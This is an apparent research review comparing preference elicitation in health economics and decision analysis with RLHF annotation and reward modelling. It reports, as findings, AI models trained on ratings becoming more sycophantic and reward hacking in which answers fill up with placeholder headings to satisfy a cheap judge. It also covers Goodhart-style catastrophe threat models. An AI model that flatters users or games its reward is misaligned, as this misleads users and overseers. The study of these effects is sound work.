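Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants differed in lasting ways, particularly over length, but a typical history of six conversations was too short to measure these differences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people prefer in general.

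People's behaviour also differed from their stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first and which they wrote to most. These models matched the person's stated favourite only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. Developers who treat attention as a sign of approval could therefore be misled, since a person may keep writing to a model because it hasn't answered their question.

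### Length, flattery and confidence

Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly several features of an answer, including its length, were associated with people's choices. For first answers, an extra 100 characters, roughly a sentence, was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Between two otherwise equally popular answers, people would choose the one that was 100 characters longer about 61 per cent of the time.

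An AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for other traits, and the researchers adjusted for length. Each extra point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement with the user, was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. The difference was 1.1 points for acting like a friend instead of a tool, and 4.9 points for specific, tailored content.

The evidence on confidence is mixed. Answers that took a clear position got no higher ratings than answers that hedged, and ranked only slightly higher. But Chen and colleagues cite 2024 research by Hosking and others in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

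These are associations, because the researchers did not vary one feature at a time. People may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected, although no answer in the study could be much longer than 100 words.

A preference for long or friendly answers isn't always a mistake either. As with a patient's loss aversion, it depends on whether the person would still endorse it after thinking it over, and a rating given right after a conversation can't show that.

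### Faults that may be untested

Loss aversion, insensitivity to ranges and forgotten objectives are well established in the older fields, but researchers may never have tested annotators for them.

People feel a loss relative to a starting point, such as what they already have. An annotator who compares two new answers has neither, so loss aversion may not arise. It could matter more when people judge a change to an assistant they already use. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same pair of answers and telling one group that the first answer comes from their current assistant. If that group chose the first answer more often, loss aversion would be one possible explanation.

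Range insensitivity could affect the weighted rubrics that some developers use to score answers. Suppose annotators say accuracy should count for 60 per cent of the score. A researcher could remove the least accurate answers, so that the rest differ little in accuracy, and ask again. The weight should fall, but the apartment and car experiments suggest many people would give the same weight as before. Direct comparisons avoid part of the problem because annotators see the actual differences between answers and don't have to state weights.

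To test for forgotten objectives, researchers could copy Bond and colleagues and ask annotators to list what they want from an answer before showing them a longer list. PRISM has some of the data needed, since participants described the AI model they wanted in their own words and scored a fixed list of qualities. Researchers could count how many of the qualities each participant scored highly are missing from that participant's description.

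### Does a large sample solve the problem?

Developers can reply that reward models learn from thousands of judgements, so individual mistakes cancel out. The standard statistical model, which Liu and colleagues describe, supports this reply because it treats annotators' errors as random. With enough choices, the estimated scores approach the true ones. Van Hout and colleagues defended England's health survey in much the same way.

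This works for random error but not for a bias that most annotators share. Suppose a careful judge would score a short, correct answer one point above a long answer with a small mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73 per cent of annotators should choose the short answer. But if everyone overrates the long answer by 1.5 points because of its length, it leads by half a point and only 38 per cent choose the short one.

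| Type of error | Expected share choosing the short answer | Likely range with 100 annotators | Likely range with 10,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 73% | 64–82% | 72–74% |
| Random error and a shared liking for length | 38% | 28–47% | 37–39% |

With 10,000 annotators, random error almost disappears. But if the annotators share a preference for longer answers, the developers will be practically certain that the longer answer is better, even though it is worse.

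The PluriHarms scores include an example of each kind of error. 22 per cent of people scored two equivalent requests about finding weaknesses in software more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences almost cancelled out. For the two reactor requests, 24 per cent of people did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of that 15-point gap but would not shrink it.

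Random error can also do some harm in a large sample. If a fifth of annotators choose by tossing a coin, the expected share choosing the short answer falls from 73 to 68 per cent, and the estimated gap between the answers shrinks from 1 point to 0.78. This doesn't matter much if all gaps shrink equally, but Keswani and colleagues found that people were less stable on hard moral choices than on easy ones. A reward model trained on such answers could understate the differences that matter in hard cases relative to differences that are easy to judge, such as formatting.

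Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove a shared bias. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the part of each participant. It favoured long answers about as strongly as people did. When given a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's top-ranked model only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the person's own ratings.

Training can then strengthen whatever the annotators reward. The models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer answers than the original model. They also scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants preferred the trained models to the original, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would probably not have reversed these changes.

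## Which elicitation methods have been tried in AI training?

Some researchers have changed the questions they ask annotators, because collecting more judgements does not remove a bias that annotators share. Several of their methods closely resemble older ones from decision analysis and health economics.

### Training the person who answers

EQ-5D interviewers have people practise on an example before the real questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) went further in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where they tried to make people choose the way the training algorithm assumes they do.

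Participants learned a simple driving game in which the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then said which path they preferred in each of a series of pairs of short paths. An algorithm that was not given the point values estimated them from these choices.

To do that, it has to assume what people are judging. They may prefer the path that scores more points, or the one that shows better driving. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. On one path, the vehicle drives three squares the wrong way and collects two coins, for a score of −1. On the other, it drives three squares towards the destination and scores −3. The first path scores more, but the best total the vehicle can reach after it is 36 points, compared with 40 after the second. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption will misinterpret people's choice.

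The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards points scored | Towards quality of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people to calculate the figure | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
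| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

Displaying the figures is only a demonstration, because developers can't calculate them without already knowing the values they want to discover. The change of wording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The effects of wording are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random jumps, one new wording shifted answers significantly towards a way of judging that the researchers had not intended.

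People who have just learned a formula will give answers that fit it, so a better fit does not prove better measurement. The game allows a stronger test because its true point values are known. The researchers checked how often the point values the algorithm inferred led to near-perfect driving, and the changes helped in most comparisons. But when people were taught to judge by points scored, the resulting driving was comparatively poor, even though their answers fitted the assumption better. The researchers attribute this to answers that are consistent with more than one set of point values.

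The participants also knew the point values before they chose, whereas annotators who judge a chatbot have to supply their own values and may form them while judging. Teaching annotators how to report a value could improve measurement, but teaching them what makes a chatbot's answer good decides the value for them. A single training session could easily do both.

The two assumptions make little difference when annotators compare single answers, as they usually do. They matter more for AI agents on long tasks, where the work so far can look good while heading in the wrong direction.

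### Asking how much better an answer is

An annotator who marks one answer as better does not say by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such comparisons cannot always identify the best model. Suppose one model gives safer medical advice and another makes fewer spelling mistakes. Two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the spelling. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

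Reward models infer how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose each. But almost everyone will reject both the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats fixing either one as an equally large improvement. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so they don't show what share of people prefer each answer.

The proof covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The standard gamble produces numbers from choices alone because one option is a lottery. Similarly, a developer could ask whether an annotator would rather correct one dangerous medical answer or a hundred spelling mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum used willingness to pay, a standard method in economics, and suggest lottery choices for future research.

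Five hired annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, though they never actually paid. In some cases they gave a multiple of a reference improvement instead of a sum of money. The annotators said the extra question added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each pair.

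In the most direct test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so people could judge each model as a whole. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model people preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on plain comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 92 per cent of those. This advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

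They also trained Mistral-7B, a small older language model, on each kind of data:

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement when the better answer was better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement when it was better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
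| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, the amounts improved results on important differences and worsened them on style. But overall agreement was barely better than chance with either method. It also depended heavily on how strictly training kept the model close to its starting point. With the amounts, agreement was 65 per cent under the loosest setting and 34 per cent under the strictest.

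Measuring preferences in money also has problems. In the casino experiments, people set prices that contradicted their choices. Annotators also differ in how freely they would spend, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This assumes that strength of feeling varies equally for everyone, which is an assumption about fairness much like the one made when averaging health values. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question of whose values count by treating the developer's preferences as the only ones that matter.

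### Asking about results instead of rules

For lung transplants in the United States, officials used Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process to help set the weights in the score that ranks patients. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which is more important when everything else is equal. They are not told how much the patients differ on either attribute, an omission Dyer had criticised in Saaty's method. They are also asked to judge means, since distance matters only because of its effects on patients and the transplant system.

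In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people about the results of a whole policy. They use six measures: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rate for socially disadvantaged patients, the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance each heart travels.

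In one question, policy B gained 10.4 years per heart and policy A gained 9.7. Policy B also raised one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5 to 67.4 per cent, but it cut the transplant rate for patients in poor areas from 62.6 to 57.2 per cent. Participants therefore compared specific changes, as in swing weighting, and did not have to say how important fairness is in general.

The program fits an additive model with six weights. Suppose instead that there are only two objectives, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights that sum to 1. In the first question, policy A is 0.4 better on the first objective and policy B is 0.4 better on the second. If a person prefers A, the first objective must have a weight above 0.5. In the next question, A is only 0.1 better on the first objective and B is 0.3 better on the second. If the person still prefers A, the weight must be above 0.75. In its first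 phase, the program asks up to 30 such questions, each aimed at the centre of the weights still possible.

This phase quickly narrows the range of possible weights but can stall before they are precise. The second phase uses a list of millions of imaginary results, each with six scores whose squares add up to 1. A person's favourite has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, if two weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 give a higher weighted total than 0.8 and 0.6.

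The program first removes results that the earlier answers have ruled out. It then draws a small random sample and asks the person the questions needed to rank it. Next, it deletes every result on the full list that could not beat the sample's winner under any weights consistent with the answers. It repeats these steps until few results are left. If the person answers consistently, the average number of questions has a proven upper limit.

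Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. They answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. This average excludes the people who gave up, after about eight questions. Each person then answered ten more questions, and the weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of those answers, or 80 per cent when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call".

The researchers averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to score well on them. They tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019:

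| Policy | Years gained per heart | Transplant rate, poor areas | Utility | Share of the perfect-foresight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 0.308 | 66% |
| Always choose the patient who gains the most years | 10.21 | 60.8% | 0.430 | 92% |
| Trained on the elicited weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 0.441 | 95% |
| Perfect foresight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 0.466 | 100% |

Most of the improvement over current policy does not depend on the elicitation. A simple rule that ignores five of the six measures reaches 92 per cent, mainly because participants gave years of life the largest weight, 0.37. The elicited weights improved the balance, particularly for patients from poor areas.

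The percentages also depend on the utility scale's zero point, so differences in utility are a better guide. The simple rule closes 77 per cent of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight, and the trained policy closes 84 per cent. Both figures still rely on the values of 26 people, who cannot represent everyone with an interest in who gets a heart.

### Choosing the most useful question

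Many details in a full set of utilities don't affect the decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed asking only the questions most likely to improve the decision. Its example was prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome, where the available tests increased the risk of miscarriage.

The prenatal testing model had 108 possible outcomes, each combining the type of test, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy was lost, and other factors. According to *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013), interviews in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so valuing all 108 would take nearly 11 hours. Practitioners also reported that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

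The program first finds the best plan based only on the spread of utilities among other women. It then calculates how much each possible question would be expected to improve the plan, using the value of information, a measure Howard introduced in 1966. It asks the question with the highest value, updates its estimates, and repeats until the expected loss from recommending the current plan is small enough.

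Suppose that being tested has an expected utility of 0.9 for half of women and 0.7 for the other half, while not being tested has an expected utility of 0.8 for everyone. Without any questions, both plans are worth 0.8 on average. If a question reveals which group a woman belongs to, the program can recommend the test to the first group only, which raises the average to 0.85. The question is therefore worth 0.05. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same recommendation.

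Each question is a standard gamble with a single probability. The program usually chooses a probability well away from the point where the woman would be indifferent, which makes the question easier to answer. It does not keep changing the probability to find that point.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utilities that earlier researchers had collected from 51 pregnant women. With a loose stopping rule, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 of utility compared with the best plan. With a stricter rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. The worst loss was 0.28 under the loose rule, which is a serious error on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.087 under the stricter rule. A program that relies on other people's utilities can stop too early for someone whose utilities are unusual.

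The current heart transplant program also chooses each question based on earlier answers. But it aims to narrow down the weights rather than settle one decision, because the researchers want to reuse the weights when the available policies change.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows why it helps to choose which pairs people compare. When people make no mistakes, an algorithm can learn from a ready-made set of comparisons to predict similar choices, but it often cannot recover the weights behind them. For example, if the more accurate answer in every pair is also the clearer one, the choices fit any combination of weights for accuracy and clarity, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which to favor when the two conflict. A developer who can choose the pairs can include some in which the more accurate answer is less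 clear.

### Giving points to criteria

Developers increasingly score answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. The scoring formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is an additive value model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting the criteria so that factual correctness counts for more than style.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how experts set such weights. Its rubrics are for testing models on legal and financial questions, but they have the same form as those used in training. The researchers recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, each a statement that is either true or false of an answer. The expert first chooses one of six levels for a criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then gives it between −10 and 10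 points, excluding 0.

Suppose an answer earns 10 points for stating the correct rule, 5 for explaining an exception and 2 for a clear layout, but loses 8 for a serious legal error. An answer that states the rule and has a clear layout, but omits the exception and makes the error, scores 10 + 2 − 8 = 4 out of a possible 17.

A true-or-false criterion has a fixed range, from unmet to met, so its points are better defined than a general weight for "accuracy". But the experts rate the importance of each criterion separately, and the published procedure includes no step for comparing one improvement with another. The experiments on range insensitivity suggest that the points will respond too little to what is at stake. A criterion about a filing deadline might get 8 points whether missing the deadline means a small fee for the client or the loss of the whole case. This is an inference, and no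 one has demonstrated the problem in these rubrics.

The risk is greater for qualities that come in degrees, because they have no fixed range. *Focal Reward* (2026) has an AI model set the training weights, with instructions to judge how relevant and important each criterion is. The criteria can include clarity and depth, but the instructions do not mention how much the answers differ in either. Since the weights come from a model, the experiments on people are only indirect evidence here.

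Adding up points also conflicts with how the highest level of importance is defined. PRBench defines critically important criteria as those without which an answer would fail. But an answer that misses a 10-point criterion and meets four optional 3-point ones scores 12, more than an answer that meets only the 10-point criterion. Splitting one subject into several criteria can also increase its weight, as it does in a value tree. Akyürek and colleagues forbid repeated criteria, which prevents double counting but doesn't prevent the extra weight that comes from splitting a subject.

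Independent experts agreed with 93.9 per cent of the PRBench criteria, but approving a criterion is easier than setting its weight. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the points in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In ten of the rubrics, the criteria that the panel rated more necessary tended to carry fewer points.

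Even sensible weights can have unintended effects, because a judge's scores may separate answers that meet a criterion from those that don't more widely on some criteria than on others. Suppose an AI judge gives an average score of 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that don't, while for another criterion the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, the first criterion has four times as much influence on the total. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that correcting for this imbalance made the rankings worse. With one judge, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the errors in it. Limiting the effect of extreme scores worked better.

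There is some evidence that weighting criteria by importance works better than weighting them equally. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an AI model compares the importance of criteria two at a time and revises inconsistent answers, a procedure much like Saaty's. The resulting weights improved the prediction of preferences by up to 5.8 per cent over equal weights. Training with them raised a small model's win rate on a chatbot benchmark by 41 per cent, while training with equal weights raised it by 14 per cent.

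Choosing the right criteria may matter more, as Dawes found for predictions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 examples with expert rubrics improved results on a separate benchmark by 8.4 percentage points. It also cites research in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than AI-written ones when the same judge applied both.

### Asking for reasons and principles

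A comparison does not show why someone prefers an answer. Zilberstein and colleagues let participants explain their choices in writing, and 13 of the 26 did. The researchers gave three AI models each person's choices and explanations and asked them to predict that person's ten further answers. The models predicted at most 79.2 per cent correctly, even when they also saw the person's weights, while the weights alone predicted 82.3 per cent.

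That is a difference of only four predictions out of 130. These models did not improve on a simple formula, but the explanations may still contain information that the models failed to use. A decision analyst would instead read the explanations to find out whether an objective is missing from the list of six.

Developers can also ask the public for general principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the rules that had broad support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests.

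Like the objectives Keeney compiled from Seagate's executives, the public's rules have no weights. People who agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should say when an honest answer would hurt, and voting on each rule separately does not settle that disagreement.

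## How does training an AI differ from advising a decision maker?

An analyst scores a few options and gives the result to a client, who decides. AI developers turn human judgements into a score and then train a model to produce whatever scores highest. This difference affects how much harm an error in the score can do and who can notice it.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts discovered part of the problem in their own work. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and the analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a client who believes it will be disappointed by that much. The effect shrinks when the projects really do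 differ, but slowly. If their true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is still 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, a mistake that Smith and Winkler fixed in a 2007 correction.)

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose each option's score is its true worth plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. True worth then accounts for half the variance in scores and, on average, half of any option's score. The highest of 10 scores averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is error, and the highest of 1,000 averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for the overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true worth, and m is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54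 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000).

A client who chose from 1,000 options instead of 10 would therefore be more disappointed but also better off, because the chosen option's true worth would be 2.29 rather than 1.09.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, and pulling unreliable estimates further. In the example this means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking. The adjustment can change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. An option that scores 2 with the usual error has an expected worth of 1, while an option that scores 1.5 with half the usual error has an expected worth of 1.2 and is therefore the better choice. The penalty that developers apply when a model moves too far from its starting point serves a similar purpose, because a reward model is least reliable for answers unlike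 the ones annotators compared.

### When more search does harm

True worth keeps rising in this example because the errors are unrelated to worth and very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a fault in the reward model adds a huge bonus to one answer in a thousand. The bonus varies in size and is unrelated to how good the answer is. If the search finds any such answers, the one with the largest bonus is chosen, and its true worth averages 0.

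| Answers searched | True worth of the winner, no fault | True worth of the winner, with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

An analyst with ten options would hardly ever run into the fault, while a search through 10,000 answers almost certainly would.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general results of this kind. If errors are independent of true worth and extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty for straying from the starting model lets true worth rise without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the model can stay close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues examined two open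 reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because both models were fairly small and, as the researchers acknowledge, errors in practice don't seem to be independent of worth.

A missing objective can do the same damage without freak errors. Someone who forgets about noise when choosing among five flats may end up in a noisy one, but nobody has searched for ways to trade quiet for space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they reward only the first two. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100.

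Suppose the two rewarded quantities start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. A little optimisation might bring all four to 5, for a total of 20. Further optimisation raises the rewarded quantities to about 7.1 and cuts the others to 0, so the total falls to about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under broad conditions, optimising an incomplete reward for long enough makes people worse off than at the start. The loss has no limit if the neglected quantities can fall far enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds that very bad outcomes remain possible even when the reward includes every attribute.

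Some scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can overrate every answer by the same amount and still rank them perfectly. Errors cause harm when they favour particular kinds of answer, such as the longer answers that many annotators prefer.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this rise and fall directly in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers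 consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" without telling the reader much.

The stronger judge is also an AI model and can be wrong, but strictness alone would not explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. Leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step reduced the damage. On science questions, the average score the stronger judge gave late in training was 57 per cent instead of 50, though still well below its peak.

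In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model on legal questions reduced its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 held-back examples. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

More human judgements would help, but the gains would grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. A much larger reward model made the comparisons, and its scores were treated as the answers' true quality. The best true quality achievable with each reward model grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only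 about 40 per cent.

### Situations nobody described

Researchers can list all 3,125 EQ-5D states, and they know some of the ranking in advance, since severe pain is worse than slight pain if nothing else changes. The states that nobody valued directly are still combinations of levels that people did value.

Nobody can list all the requests that people will send to an AI model, or all the answers it might give. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward model has to generalise to new answers, new requests and people who were not among the annotators. There is seldom an agreed ranking of answers to check it against. Correcting a mistake makes an answer better, but there is no rule for deciding whether a blunt answer to a grieving person is better than a gentle, vaguer one.

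A reward model can have much the same form as a value set. It multiplies features of an answer by weights and adds up the results. Norway's value set needs eight numbers, while Liu and colleagues list 8,192 features for a reward model built on one version of the language model LLaMA. These features come from the language model rather than from a list of objectives. They can represent interactions, so adding them up is less restrictive than it is for health. But the features don't have plain names, so developers can't show annotators the weights and ask whether they look right.

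Training also changes which answers the reward model has to score. As the AI model learns, its answers become less like the ones the annotators compared, so those comparisons provide less evidence for scoring the new answers. Health economists don't have this problem, because publishing a value set does not create new health states.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to supply for an extremely capable AI to safely pursue a fixed reward for outcomes. They assume that most possible outcomes are far worse than the present, and that pursuing an arbitrary goal would probably lead to one of these worse outcomes. Under their conditions, the designers would need to supply an impractical amount of information, and an annotator's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit.

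Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. If it did nothing, the grid would carry on as before, and if it acted at random, it would struggle to get a change accepted. Only a highly competent AI could cause a catastrophe. They find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their conclusion depends on the assumption about outcomes and on the reward staying fixed.

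### Who can reject the result?

Decision analysts and their clients rarely treat a score as final. Oregon's commissioners abandoned their formula after seeing the preliminary list, and the US Department of Energy passed over the nuclear waste site that ranked second. Clients who overrule a model may be mistaken, but being able to overrule it lets them act on values that the model left out.

Annotators seldom get that chance. Developers combine each annotator's choices with thousands of others to train a model that the annotator may never knowingly use. If the model writes three pages in reply to a yes-or-no question, the annotators who preferred longer answers have no way to say they didn't mean that. The PRISM follow-up was an exception, because participants did judge models trained on the ratings.

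Developers see what the trained model does and can refuse to release it, so they are closer to a client's position. But in doing so they apply their own values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers make, such as whom to ask, how to word the instructions and how to combine conflicting answers. Technical reports often explain these choices only in part or not at all. One way to validate annotations is to compare them with the designers' own answers. This can reveal annotators who misunderstood the task, but it can also screen out people who understood it and disagreed.

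In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, later correction is valuable because people can benefit from optimising an incomplete reward if they can change which attributes it covers as they go. The designers of the recommendation system could see diversity falling and start to reward it before the total dropped below its starting level. They would have to notice in time, which is harder for attributes that are difficult to measure, such as community well-being.

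### One score for people who disagree

Health economists combine people's preferences openly, by averaging their utilities. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's choices also combines their preferences, but may never have decided how. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

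Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. The last column shows the scores a reward model would learn under the Bradley-Terry formula, with C's score set to 0.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
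| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B ranks first, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. The learned scores imply that 58 per cent would choose B over A.

B may well be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. C's influence is harder to defend. Everyone considers C worse than B, yet without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If developers compare randomly sampled answers, B ranks first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, so the result can depend on how often the starting model writes C. The Analytic Hierarchy Process had a similar fault: adding a copy of one option changed which option came first.

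The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI model that advises pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. RLHF would train the model to mention it less. If the information is worth 10 points to each of 20 low-income users and minus 1 point to each of the other 80 users, mentioning the grant is worth 120 points in total, but the answer without it wins 80 per cent of the comparisons. Averaging utilities would favour including the information, provided that a point means the same for everyone.

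People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 annotators who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's count would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Paid annotators seldom know enough about the training to try this, but an organised group of users might.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real pipelines differ from this setup and produce different results. Some developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins and would put A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single person judges each pair, but Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) cites a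 proof that standard reward fitting can violate even a unanimous preference.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives:

- Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide when people disagree. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, it detected the conflict. Marking down answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers in which a user had tricked a chatbot into breaking its rules.
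- *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a reward model for each annotator and then combining them with an explicit voting rule.
- Nash learning, which Halpern and colleagues describe, skips the single score and looks for a model whose answers people would prefer, on balance, to those of any other model. In the example it would choose A.
- Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They also study rules that nobody can manipulate by lying, such as following the preferences of one person drawn at random.

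To give each annotator a separate reward model, or to limit the harm to each person or group, developers must know who gave each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Someone still has to choose the rule, but they would at least have to say which one.

### What developers can test

In other respects AI developers are much better placed than analysts. Whitfill and Slocum got more judgements from five annotators than Norway's researchers got from 1,237 people. Developers can also test how a question's wording affects the answers by randomly assigning annotators to different versions. With 1,000 annotators per version, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points, which is much smaller than the 26-point difference in the lung cancer experiment.

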